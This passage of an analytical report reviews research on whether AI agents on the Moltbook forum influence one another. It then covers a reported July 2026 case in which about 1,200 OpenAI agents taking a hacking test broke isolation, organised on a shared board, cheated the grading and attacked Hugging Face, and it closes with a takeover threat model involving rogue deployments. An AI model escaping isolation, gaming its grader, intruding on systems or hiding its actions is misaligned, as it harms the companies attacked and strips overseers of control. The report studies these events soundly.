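The exact percentage of Moltbook written by people can't be determined, because none of the famous cases comes with a full record of what the owner told the agent. Almost none of the famous content is usable as evidence that agents were planning or coordinating on their own. The faked screenshots provide no such evidence. The encryption campaign, the lobster religion and the lockout may all contain plenty of text that an agent composed, but in each case a person had an obvious motive or is the only witness.

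The posts about consciousness can more safely count as evidence of what the models tend to write. Li found 14,783 posts and comments that matched his keywords, and models also turn to this subject in experiments where no owner is steering them. Even if a person started the theme on Moltbook, the models could have continued it without that person.

For anything beyond that, researchers have to use the posts that nobody screenshotted. A few hundred dictated manifestos hardly affect an average over a million posts, but a comment farm like the one on 5 February can change it a lot. Researchers measuring how agents treat one another therefore have to find and remove such accounts first.

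## Whether agents on Moltbook influence one another

Both the preview view and the roleplay view assume that agents on Moltbook influence one another to some degree. If they don't, the forum is only many separate runs, and researchers could understand the population by studying its members one at a time.

Agents on Moltbook read each other's posts before they comment, so they influence one another at least a little, but that effect can end with the visit. Socialisation is a lasting change in an agent's behaviour caused by interaction with other agents. On Moltbook, a change lasts only if it is saved in the agent's notes or persona file. Owners edit those files too, so a lasting change in an agent's behaviour doesn't prove that other agents caused it.

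### Four tests from the first twelve days

Li and colleagues looked for socialisation in 290,251 posts and 1,836,711 comments made between Moltbook's launch and 8 February. They count a change as socialisation only if it goes beyond both an agent's ordinary drift and the effects of outside events, so they include a baseline in each of their tests of votes and comments.

Three of the four tests compare the meanings of posts. A small language model turns each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for posts with similar meanings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if the posts have the same meaning and about 0 if they are unrelated.

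To measure drift, they took every agent with at least ten posts, split its posts into an earlier and a later half, and averaged the embeddings of each half. Most agents' averages moved only modestly, and the agents that posted most moved least. The agents moved in unrelated directions and were as likely to move away from the site's overall average as towards it.

Li and colleagues think heavy posters settle on a persona early, though they allow that small samples make the other agents look less steady. Sampling noise could in fact produce the whole difference. If s is the average similarity between two posts by the same agent, and n is the number of posts in each half, then an agent that never changes will show

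similarity of the two halves ≈ s ÷ (s + (1 − s)/n)

If s were 0.3, a value made up for illustration, an agent with ten posts would appear to drift by 0.32 and an agent with a hundred posts by 0.04, even though neither had changed. The finding that agents don't move towards the site's average is more reliable, because this kind of noise mostly cancels out across many agents.

The test of votes asks whether agents write more of what other agents liked. Li and colleagues divided each agent's history into blocks of, for example, ten posts and picked out the 30% with the highest scores and the 30% with the lowest. They then checked whether the agent's next block moved towards the popular posts and away from the unpopular ones:

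net progress = increase in distance from unpopular posts − increase in distance from popular posts

For the baseline, they shuffled the scores within each block and repeated the calculation. Net progress centred on zero and looked almost the same with real scores as with shuffled ones. The result was the same when they compared wording instead of meaning.

This is good evidence that votes don't train the agents, but it doesn't show why. An agent can respond to its scores only if it looks them up, and the study doesn't measure how often agents do that. Downvotes were also rare. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* counted 3,415,904 upvotes and 11,197 downvotes by 4 February, about 305 to 1.

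The commenting test comes closest to testing for contagion. Whenever an agent commented on a post, Li and colleagues compared that post with about 20 of the agent's posts from before the comment and 20 from after. If agents absorb what they discuss, their later posts should be more similar to the post they commented on. The baseline used random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on, to account for topics that everyone was discussing. The average change in similarity was again about zero, and the two distributions largely overlapped.

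Finally, they looked for lasting leaders by ranking the agents each day with PageRank, which gives an agent a high score if other high-scoring agents comment on it. The top agents' share of the total score fell sharply after the first few days. A few agents stood out each day, but they weren't the same ones from day to day.

They also posted 45 questions asking agents to name influential accounts or notable posts. Only 15 got comments, and only one got valid recommendations, which disagreed with each other. I give this test little weight because 81% of posts on the site received comments, but only a third of these questions did.

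Li and colleagues call the overall pattern "interaction without influence".

### What those tests could miss

The commenting test needs agents that wrote at least 20 posts before a comment and 20 after it. The average poster in the data wrote about 7.5 posts, so most agents can't qualify. Three spam accounts wrote about a quarter of all the comments, and any of them that also posted regularly could supply a huge number of the test's cases, even though spam accounts are unlikely to be influenced by other agents.

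Averaging over 20 posts also hides brief effects. Suppose an agent takes up another agent's theme in one of its next 20 posts, and that post's similarity to the original rises from 0.2 to 0.7. The average rises by only 0.025. If one comment in a hundred had such an effect, the overall average would rise by 0.00025, too little to see on a chart.

More importantly, the tests measure only what agents write about, so an agent that copied a malicious command from the forum but kept posting about the same topics would look stable. The results are strong evidence against a general drift towards shared opinions in the first twelve days, but much weaker evidence against agents occasionally adopting a trick or an instruction, which is what a security failure would require.

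### Many comments, little conversation

Reply patterns also suggest that agents mostly did not engage with what others said. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) mapped who replied to whom among 6,159 active agents in the first three and a half days. In that period, 94.6% of posts received a comment, and the median wait for the first one was 24 seconds. But 93.5% of comments received no reply. (Leif Weatherby's figure of more than 90% of posts without a response probably comes from this count, which covers comments, not posts.) The average comment had a depth of 1.07, where 1 is a comment on the post itself and 2 is a reply to that comment. Human threads on Reddit commonly reach a depth of 10 or more when a conversation develops.

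Holtz also measured reciprocity, the share of reply links that run in both directions. It was 0.197, so if one agent had replied to another, the chance that the other had ever replied back was about one in five. Holtz cites rates of 0.3 to 0.7 for some human networks. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* found that reciprocity was only 0.129 among 22,021 agents by 4 February. Mass commenting explains some of the low reciprocity. One account had links to 16,879 others, about 8% of all links in the network, and few of those agents were likely to reply.

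*Fast Response or Silence* (2026) found that replies in Moltbook's first week were fast if they came at all, and concludes that conversations failed for lack of replies rather than slow ones. That makes sense for agents that visit on a timer, because to continue a conversation an agent has to return to the thread, notice the reply and have a reason to answer.

There were exceptions. *MoltGraph* (2026) found a pair of agents, moltalphahk and ahmiao, that had replied to each other 137 and 123 times. It also reports that comments often set off quick activity by other agents, even without a direct reply, and concludes that one agent's text can systematically steer others. The timing alone can't show that, because many agents responding independently to the same popular post would also comment in quick succession. A proper test would hide some comments from a random half of the agents and compare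 what the two halves did next.

### Eight months later

Twelve days is a short time for a society to form, so later data matter. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia extended their study of Moltbook in October, and it now covers 27 January to 6 October.

| | February version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 369,209 | 4,189,979 |
| Comments collected | 3,026,275 | 19,617,496 |
| Agents that posted or commented | 46,690 | 184,909 |
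| Growth of upvotes with thread size (exponent) | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The site grew in total, but daily posts fell from about 40,000 at the end of the February study to an average of about 16,000 since. From June, the researchers collected only about 85% of new posts, but that gap is much too small to explain the drop.

Agents also seem to have interacted less over time. The share of posts with at least one comment was 94.6% in Holtz's data, 81% in Li and colleagues' data, and 44% in the October data. The October figure excludes posts that spam bots had flooded, which made up 0.8% of the total but held about half of all the comments collected. The remaining posts have about 2.3 comments on average. The three studies collected and filtered their data differently, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but there is no sign here that agents commented more with experience.

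The depth of threads is harder to judge. In February, 69.5% of the threads examined had no replies to comments, and the October version still describes most threads as flat. It also reports that the distribution of depth, adjusted for thread size, now has two peaks instead of one. This may be because a minority of threads turned into real exchanges, or because more pairs of agents got stuck answering each other, which can easily happen with scripts.

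Other patterns have lasted. A few posts and communities get far more attention than a typical one. Attention also fades quickly. In February, a ten-hour-old post drew new comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post, much as on Twitter. In the October data, a post received 98.3% of its first three days' comments on the first day.

Moltbook differs most clearly from human forums in its upvotes. On Reddit, a thread with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it gets about six times as many (10^0.79 ≈ 6.2). De Marzo, Marin and Garcia tested four explanations: hidden downvotes, the author's standing, votes that stop arriving before comments do, and arguments that attract replies but no approval. None explained the gap. They didn't test whether the same agents comment repeatedly in the larger threads. An agent can comment many times but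 is supposed to vote only once, so a few persistent commenters would make a thread longer without adding more votes.

### Communities that change by turnover

Moltbook's communities grew apart. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) followed 42 of the site's topical forums for about 18 weeks. The average difference between two forums' vocabularies rose from 0.39 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 means identical. Posts across the whole site became more varied, while posts within a forum tended to become more alike. Within individual forums, posts became significantly more alike in 12 and significantly more varied in 8.

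The apparent culture of Moltbook's communities changed because of which agents joined and left. The agents that stayed longest did not change how they wrote. Newcomers' first posts already resembled those in the forum they chose, and agents whose posts were typical of a forum stayed active longer.

The finding about newcomers is partly trivial. Li, Han and colleagues compared each first post with the forum it was posted in and with another picked at random, and a post about cryptocurrency will naturally be closer to a cryptocurrency forum. The result for long-standing members is more informative, and it fits the earlier finding that agents ignore votes. Typical posts do score a little better, but by the study's estimate, being 0.1 closer to the forum's average meaning goes with a rise of only about 3% in one plus the post's score.

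In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) followed 30,076 regularly active agents between January and June. They found that each agent's output became less varied over the weeks and slightly more similar to other agents' output. They compared each post with the five most similar posts by other agents, whereas Li, Han and colleagues averaged over random pairs. Both studies can be right despite their apparent contradiction, because posts can form tighter groups while the groups move apart.

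Lai and colleagues also found that the agents moved modestly away from what people were writing on Reddit over the same months, which should not happen if agents simply copied Reddit. But agents could grow more similar without influencing one another, because thousands of them run on the same few models and may fall back on the same habits when they run out of material. The study's interviews suggest that the agents whose output stayed fresh had owners who kept supplying new material.

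### Lifelike statistics from simple rules

Some researchers see signs of a society in the short chains of links between agents and in the few agents that have far more connections or activity than the rest. Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks* that a core of 0.9% of agents held a large share of the connections. The median account had written two posts and one comment, while the busiest had written 120,969 comments. Connections and activity are unequal in much the same way on human platforms.

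Holtz warns that such patterns also arise without social interaction. On a forum, the ranking of posts may be enough to produce them. If every agent comments on whatever post is at the top of the page, a few posts will collect most of the comments, even if no agent reads the other comments or remembers who wrote them. Default settings have a similar effect. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that the communities Moltbook shows to every new agent were far larger than expected from the rest of the distribution.

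A different group of agents provides unusually clear evidence of influence. In June 2026, OpenAI agents taking a timed test discovered they could edit a small public wiki and used it to share answers. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studied 1,201 usernames from the complete record of edits, then simulated agents that follow one rule. Each newcomer starts a new page 26% of the time, and otherwise picks an entry at random from the last 100 in the wiki's list of recent edits.

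| Agents that met on a page | Share of real pages | Share of simulated pages |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 21% | 19% |
| At least 10 | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| At least 20 | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| At least 40 | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The simulated agents ignore a page's subject, quality and authors. A few pages still become crowded, because each edit puts a page back on the list where the next agent will see it. So a heavy tail in activity on Moltbook is very weak evidence that its agents have relationships, norms or leaders.

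### Conventions in controlled experiments

Language models can influence one another. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, published in Science Advances in 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had agents play a naming game in groups of 24 to 200. In each round, two agents each picked a name from a shared list, gaining points if the names matched and losing points if they didn't. Agents remembered only their own recent rounds, and nobody told them that they belonged to a larger group, but the groups still settled on a shared name.

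A committed minority of agents that always use a different name can also overturn an established convention. *Got a Secret?* (2026), a study of privacy among agents, describes this as a critical mass effect, in which little happens until the minority reaches a certain size. Damon Centola and colleagues reported in 2018 that, in a similar experiment with people, that size was about 25% of the group.

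The tipping point depends on how agents respond to what they see, so no single percentage applies to all of them. If agents in a large, randomly mixing group use whichever name was more common in their last five encounters, the threshold is about 16.5%. A committed minority of 15% raises its name to only about a fifth of all uses. With a minority of 17%, the new name slowly takes over the whole group.

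The agents on the wiki followed a different rule. De Marzo and colleagues found that the chance of an agent using a word or format was close to the share of that form already on the page. Agents also had habits of their own, which showed up even when a page contained only the alternative. These were weak for terms coined on the wiki and stronger for things such as number formats. The fitted rule was

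P(form A) = a + (1 − a − b) × share of form A in view

where a and b are the chances of an agent writing A or B out of habit. For the coined terms, a and b added up to about 0.09.

This rule has no tipping point. Suppose a and b are equal, so the two forms start out level, and writers committed to one form then produce 10% of what everyone sees. The others' use of that form rises from 50% to about 75%. For formats, where a and b added up to 0.28, the same 10% would raise it to only about 60%. Even a small group can therefore shift such a population, especially on matters where the model has no default.

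The wiki agents show that influence can be strong without lasting socialisation. Most were active for only about two hours, and they kept no memories afterwards. When choosing usernames, they relied heavily on the 30 most recent names and very little on the 30 before those. *Got a Secret?* reaches a similar conclusion from its own tests. In an extreme case, an agent that had read posts treating personal disclosures as normal revealed sensitive details in 27 of 29 messages. Having the posts in its input was enough, and it didn't need to adopt a community's norms first.

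The experiments and Moltbook differ most in what agents gain by agreeing. Players in the naming game scored points for a match and had a short list of names to choose from. The wiki agents needed the next agent to understand their notes. On Moltbook, an agent that ignores everyone loses nothing it would notice, and it has thousands of topics to choose from. I therefore expect conventions on Moltbook mainly where agents need to use the same tool or format. I expect much stronger influence in groups with a shared task, such as the OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July.

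More influence wouldn't necessarily make a group smarter. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) had networked agents search a space for the best location. The language models copied each other more than human players did, but how much a model copied was only weakly correlated with how well it scored (0.25, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for two standard search algorithms). Alex Tabarrok's idea of a network that gets smarter depends on agents copying what works, and these agents mostly copied regardless of what worked.

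### When a text would spread

The danger Karpathy described doesn't require most agents to change. It requires a text that each carrier passes on to more than one other agent, on average. Epidemiologists call the equivalent number for a disease R:

R = agents exposed per day × chance that each adopts the text × days each one carries it

"Adopting" a text here means posting it again or acting on it in a way that exposes others. If R is below 1, each round of carriers is smaller than the last and the text dies out. If R is above 1, it spreads until it runs out of new agents or somebody stops it. All the inputs in this table are illustrative:

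| Agents exposed per day | Chance of adoption | Days carried | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 2 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 5% | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.2% | 60 | 2.4 |

With an R of 0.4, a text planted in 100 agents reaches about 67 more before it disappears. With an R of 2, ten rounds of copying would turn 100 carriers into about 100,000 new ones, if there were enough agents left to reach. In the last row, only one agent in 500 adopts the text, but it still spreads because it stays in those agents' files for two months. The lobster church's install command, which rewrote an agent's persona and memory files, would have made its text persist in the same way.

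No one has measured any of the three inputs on Moltbook. The site's public data show who wrote a post but not which agents read it, and agents' private notes aren't public. The evidence suggests a low R for ordinary posts, since posts lose most of their attention within a day and agents rarely take up the subjects they comment on. Papadopoulos and colleagues likewise found that no idea of this kind had spread very successfully on the site.

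Repeated messages do not by themselves show that agents influence one another. Holtz found that 34.1% of messages in the first days were exact duplicates, and seven templates accounted for 16.1% of all messages. The most common template, with 2,623 copies, complained that agents were "drowning in text" and burning GPUs, much like the comments of the agent that had orders to save the environment. If one account posted all the copies, many agents saw the text and none of them adopted it. Better evidence of spread would be a growing number of separate accounts posting the same text, preferably accounts with different owners.

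De Marzo, Marin and Garcia make a much more alarming claim. They write that the network has no epidemic threshold, so misinformation could persist indefinitely and reach every agent through the most connected ones. They rely on a 2001 result by Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani about very large networks with extremely heavy tails. In that model, the infection rate per link, relative to the rate of recovery, has to exceed

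average number of links ÷ average of the squared number of links

A few very large hubs make the denominator very large. In the data from *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, one account with 16,879 links is enough to push the threshold below about 0.0015.

But the model assumes an infection can travel along every link, in either direction. A link on Moltbook shows that one agent commented on another's post, and the biggest hubs appear to be accounts that comment on everything. Such an account can put a text in front of thousands of agents, but the text spreads further only if some of them repeat it or act on it.

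## What about 1,200 OpenAI agents did together in July 2026

Agents on Moltbook had a place to meet but very little to do together. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents the same kind of task and tried to keep them apart, but some of them built their own place to meet.

The tasks came from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent receives a program with a known security flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't give enough access. Many agents with impossible tasks kept looking for other ways to pass, and some noticed that other agents were active on a system they all used. About 1,200 agents broke out of their isolation and tried together to cheat on the grading.

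The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that hundreds of agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, and that most of them wanted information about the grading. Before this account, most people had imagined something much smaller. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, written in July, described a single AI that attacked Hugging Face because it thought the company might have the answer key.

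### How the board grew

An agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 started the main message board on the evening of 8 July. It had concluded that its task was impossible, and it asked other agents for ideas.

| Time | Agents taking part | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Three hours after the first message | 53 | 1,188 |
| Six hours after | 76 | 1,953 |
| End of 13 July | About 1,200 | Over 70,000, including files |

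The board's growth did not keep speeding up by itself. Only 23 agents joined in the second three hours, and much of the later growth came from new batches of agents OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the test never found the board.

The agents had also started another board about five hours earlier, but it never became popular. Cotra compares the two to MySpace and Facebook in her interview with Patel, *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*. The same models with the same kind of task produced both boards, so chance or convenience evidently played some part in which one caught on.

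The investigators sorted most of the messages by their opening words, which gives a rough idea of what the agents used the board for.

| Kind of message, 7 to 13 July | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Replies, updates and ideas | 37,386 | 53% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 27% |
| Results | 6,716 | 10% |
| Coordination | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 | 4% |

At least 24,778 messages, over a third of the total, were replies that named a sender or recipient. Wijk and colleagues suspect the true number is much higher. In Moltbook's first days, hardly any comments got a reply. The two counts measure slightly different things, but the difference is large enough to show that the July agents were holding conversations.

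### A division of labour among near-copies

About 95% of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face were instances of one unreleased research model, which OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model". Nearly all the others were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. But the agents differed in their tasks, their starting times and how much work their remaining budgets allowed, which gave them a basis for dividing the work. An agent's remaining budget seems to have had a lot to do with the role it took.

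About ten hours after the board opened, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The new agent thought the board had "too many duplicate efforts" and began assigning work.

It sent hundreds of assignments, and many of the agents that accepted them passed parts of the work on to others. The investigators estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, with its share falling from around 20% on 9 July to around 5% by 11 July. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Because the sample was small, the true share of agents could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

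Based on these numbers, the successor seems to have been more a busy organiser than a commander, since other agents sent about nine in ten assignments. Agents with the same task formed their own teams, and the successor had some long-running agents look for volunteers among agents with little budget left. By the time of the attack, other coordinators had become more important.

### Holds, vetoes and mailboxes

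The agents developed rules for sharing things that only one of them could safely use or change at a time. An agent could be the "owner" of a shared file, post HOLD to make others wait, or VETO a plan.

These rules sometimes worked well. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to replace the file, since only the owner was supposed to change it. It looked up how the team had handled a similar case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. When the owner returned, it thanked the other agent.

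In another case, an agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, and took silence as permission. Some agents ignored holds, and one complained angrily that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD.

Perhaps the strangest veto came while agents on the board were also organising a break-in. One agent wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to some data, but worried that this might be a form of manipulation, so it asked the board first. Another agent vetoed the email for that reason, and the first agent obeyed.

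The agents gradually adopted a convention of keeping personal mailboxes. The first clear example appeared on 9 July and received no messages. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently, because the main list had become too long to read. It told the others how to use its mailbox, and the idea caught on slowly. Some hours later, an agent looked at another's mailbox, decided mailboxes were a useful new convention, and made its own, which eventually held 124 entries.

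This is unusually direct evidence that one agent influenced another, because the investigators could read the second agent's reasoning as it copied the idea. The Moltbook studies had to infer influence from changes in what agents posted.

The agents also dealt with false identities. On 13 July, one admitted that it had mistakenly posted under another agent's name and set off an action nobody wanted. By the end of that day, 19 agents had adopted digital signatures, which let readers check that messages came from the same sender, and had signed 429 messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

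### Could one agent have done it alone?

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. If so, this is the first strong example in this report of agents achieving something together that none of them could have achieved alone.

However, nobody gave a single agent the same total amount of work to see how far it would get. The investigators say they don't know how hard some of the milestones were, or how much of the coordination helped and how much only distracted. By 13 July the agents hadn't found the general solution they wanted.

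A better argument is that the agents ran experiments no single agent could have completed. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it couldn't learn from what happened afterwards. Some agents set up experiments whose results would reach the board only after their own runs had ended, and other agents used those results to design the next attempt. A longer run would not have let one agent do this alone.

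Agents on the board were also able to correct some mistakes, which Alex Tabarrok's smarter network would need to do. For example, the agents' computers sometimes restarted without warning, and an early theory blamed a shortage of memory. The theory lost support after others reported restarts when memory use was low. When an agent predicted the next wave of restarts from very little data, others soon pointed out that the prediction had failed. Later, an agent set up automatic logs to record the exact times of restarts.

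But the agents never corrected their biggest mistake through the board. They believed that the grader would read their records and disqualify any agent that had found the right answer in the wrong way. They had good reason to believe this, because the published description of ExploitGym includes such a check, but OpenAI's version didn't have one. Cotra told Patel that within about four hours of the board's opening, the agents already had answers that would have passed. They spent the next several days trying to get past the nonexistent check.

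Any agent could observe a restart but not its own grade. Adding agents that held the same belief and lacked the same information did not help, as one would expect from near-copies whose errors are strongly correlated.

### Agents that risked their own task

Some of the group's experiments could make the agent that ran them fail its test. Wijk and colleagues saw some volunteers crash or end their own runs while giving the board useful information. Recruiters mostly approached agents that had little budget left or thought they could no longer pass because they had seen an answer they shouldn't have.

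One agent, KAM1196A, promised to take part and then asked for two more hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that KAM1196A had no score left to lose and that the result would help hundreds. KAM1196A ran what it called an "emotional check", noted that its gut was against the idea, and decided to keep its promise. The investigators did not confirm that it went ahead.

Some people objected, as Patel reports, that an agent which already thinks it is doomed isn't making much of a sacrifice. The cost of volunteering is easy to write down:

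cost to the agent = chance of passing if it refuses − chance of passing if it volunteers

An agent that thinks it has a 1% chance of passing can lose at most one percentage point by volunteering, while one that thinks it has a 60% chance could lose up to 60 (both figures are invented). The best-documented cases fit this objection fairly well. One recruit still had a very large budget, but agreed after reasoning that its utility was "maybe already near zero". The agent that first proposed one line of experiments withdrew from its own experiment minutes before submitting, because it put the risk to its task above 10% and thought the benefit was smaller.

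There is therefore strong evidence that the agents would help others when they had little to lose, but only weak evidence that they would make sacrifices to do so. An agent that cared only about its own task would have no reason to help, even if it lost nothing by helping. The agents were wrong about the check, so some that thought they were sure to fail may have given up a real chance to pass.

### Why about 700 joined the attack

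The attack on Hugging Face began as a minor part of the agents' research into the grading. Early on 11 July, one agent got a first result from the company's systems, and hundreds soon dropped other work to join. The share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%, and about 700 took part in all. The board's best-known organiser sent some agents into the attack but was not one of its main coordinators.

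An AI model labelled the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour, with several reasons allowed per agent. It found that 97 agents mentioned information about the grader or access to it, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' work. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels carefully, but the pattern suggests that most of these agents joined to get something useful for their own test.

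Many of the agents had only a vague idea of how the attack would help. Patel compared them to people who come across a riot and decide to join in by flipping a bus, and Cotra agreed it was a little like that.

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another acknowledged it was out of bounds but continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases of an agent considering telling a human, and none did. Some thought it wasn't their job or that there was nobody to tell, although they had internet access by then.

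At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 of the attack's leading coordinators. The investigators suspect an outside process stopped them but don't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

### Does the roleplay explanation still work?

Some of the agents wrote as if they were in a story. One wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Another told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", the video game term for a death that can't be undone. A third reasoned, "We should obey collective." A model that has read a lot of fiction about hive minds and doomed soldiers could easily produce these lines.

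Cotra told Patel that until their third visit to OpenAI, the investigators did not know how much of the agents' talk about holds and vetoes had any function and how much was "some sort of weird play-acting". They settled the question by matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and by following projects from the first proposal to working results. Agents often waited when told to hold and often carried out assignments they had accepted.

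The July agents therefore pass Scott Alexander's test of causes and effects much more clearly than anything on Moltbook did. They discussed real obstacles, and their messages changed what other agents did on real computers. The intrusion at Hugging Face was also real, however theatrical the messages behind it were, which contradicts the roleplay view's prediction that alarming behaviour will mostly stay on the forum.

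Nobody had asked the agents to form a society. Each agent was told to use one specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. But training may have prepared them to form one. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the models had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and agents may have treated requests on the message board as instructions. Several researchers also said these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

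According to Patel, OpenAI reported that it had trained a version of Sol to be more persistent and to cooperate with other agents, and that agents had built an extensive board during that training. The LessWrong post *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* argues that training models while such a board was active created a feedback loop of bad behaviour. If that is right, the July agents had already learned to cooperate in training, and the incident is weaker evidence of what any large group of language models would do. A habit learned in training is also harder to dismiss than a role, because the model carries it into later tasks.

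A reader of Cotra's later post suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating and hiding information were useful for that. This explains most of the reasons for joining the attack, but it explains less well the experiments that could help only other agents, unless the models had come to treat the group's success as part of the task.

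### What Moltbook lacked

| | Moltbook | OpenAI's agents in July |
|---|---|---|
| Shared goal | None | Passing the same test |
| How agents judged an idea | Mostly votes | By trying it and reporting the result |
| Main model | Claude Opus 4.5 in the first week | A stronger, unreleased OpenAI research model |
| Owners | Thousands, with mostly unknown instructions | None, and the investigators knew the instructions |
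| Time spent | Short scheduled visits | Continuous runs, many lasting several days |

The shared goal gave agents a reason to read what others wrote. An agent stuck on an impossible task might find another that had worked on the same problem for hours. The agents could also check one another's claims. When one announced a useful result, others tried to reproduce it, and if they succeeded, more agents joined in.

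Unlike Moltbook's agents, which visited only occasionally, the July agents ran continuously, so they could ask a question, keep working and act on the answer within minutes. Agents with days to work and a successor to take over their notes are also much less likely to leave what Alexander called a "graveyard of abandoned projects."

The July case is better evidence than Moltbook's famous posts because its agents had no owners, whatever effect that had on them. The investigators had the agents' original instructions, actions and recorded reasoning, and nothing suggests that a person was steering the group.

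But these differences all came at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The comparison doesn't show that Moltbook's agents would have organised themselves if given a shared task, or that the July model would have done so on an ordinary forum. Researchers could find out by changing one feature at a time in a sealed environment, for example by giving agents a common task but no way to check results.

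### Six days with the transcripts

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. On the first two visits they worked with a selected set of about 285 transcripts, which they later found covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then gave them a much fuller set. To check it, they picked 100 messages at random and found the agent behind the message, or a likely one, for 99 of them. With a sample of that size, about 5% of all the messages could still be unaccounted for, but the investigators clearly had most of the record.

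Agents falsified small entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, as experiments. The investigators found no large-scale falsification, but they acknowledge that skilful tampering would be hard to detect.

Reading everything was the bigger problem, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Sol wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. It made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it didn't make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious and deceptive.

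They warn that this may have made the agents look more innocent than they were, or their coordination more impressive. The second possibility matters for the argument about roleplay, because a model that takes "teams", "owners" and "deadlines" at face value could describe a confused crowd as a well-run organisation. Message counts are less affected by this problem than the stories, and the investigators traced some of the stories back to specific messages and actions.

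Sol had also taken part in the attack. Platformer highlighted that the investigators admitted they couldn't rule out that Sol had lied to them. They noticed no specific lie but weren't confident they would have noticed one.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited the investigators to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they had to paraphrase others, and it removed details of budgets and the main model's training. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they mark. METR took no payment, but the investigators admit that they thought about keeping good relations with AI companies when negotiating the text.

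The report's most serious gap is its lack of experiments. OpenAI had deactivated the main model, so the investigators couldn't run it again without the board, with a solvable task or with different instructions. Their agreed questions also didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour. The report is therefore strong evidence of what the agents did, but much weaker evidence of why they did it.

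The investigators' account also stops on 13 July, while OpenAI's covers later events. According to passages Patel quotes from OpenAI's report, agents turned to the company's internal networks between 13 and 19 July and gained "full administrative access to a research cluster". Cotra, who had not seen that report before publication, thinks its timeline shows that agents on a newer model found the old messages and finished a project that had failed during the period she studied. OpenAI's account should therefore replace the investigators' finding that the project hadn't succeeded.

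80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* likewise attributes the later break-in to agents from a separate test, which had found access keys the earlier group left behind but had not attacked Hugging Face. The later agents' activity finally set off OpenAI's alarm on 19 July. So the first group's notes and keys were useful to agents that had never worked with it. Moltbook also has a lasting record, but no one has shown later agents using it to finish a difficult project.

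### Cotra's "more than 50%"

Two days after the investigation came out, Cotra wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) that the incident felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with the cheating that people knew of six months earlier. In a takeover, AI systems take control away from people. This is different from a takeoff, though a takeoff could make a takeover easier. *Alone again facing the possibility of AI takeover* quotes what appears to be her original wording, which doesn't say how a takeover would happen. She added an explanation on 30 August in response to readers' questions.

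In a typical case from early 2026, her starting point, a single agent altered a test to make it pass or opened a file of answers. By July, more than a thousand agents were working together on long projects to cheat the grading and hide what they had done. She thinks another jump of this size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could motivate agents to set up a "rogue deployment", copies of a model that keep running inside the company without its knowledge. She expects frontier agents to be able to do this within six months.

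She argues that the agents could then bring newer models into the group and weaken the systems meant to catch them. Meanwhile, the company would hand more and more of its work to the same models, until the group controlled both the company and the development of later AI systems. By then, governments and armies might depend on those systems, which would give the group a way to seize power by force.

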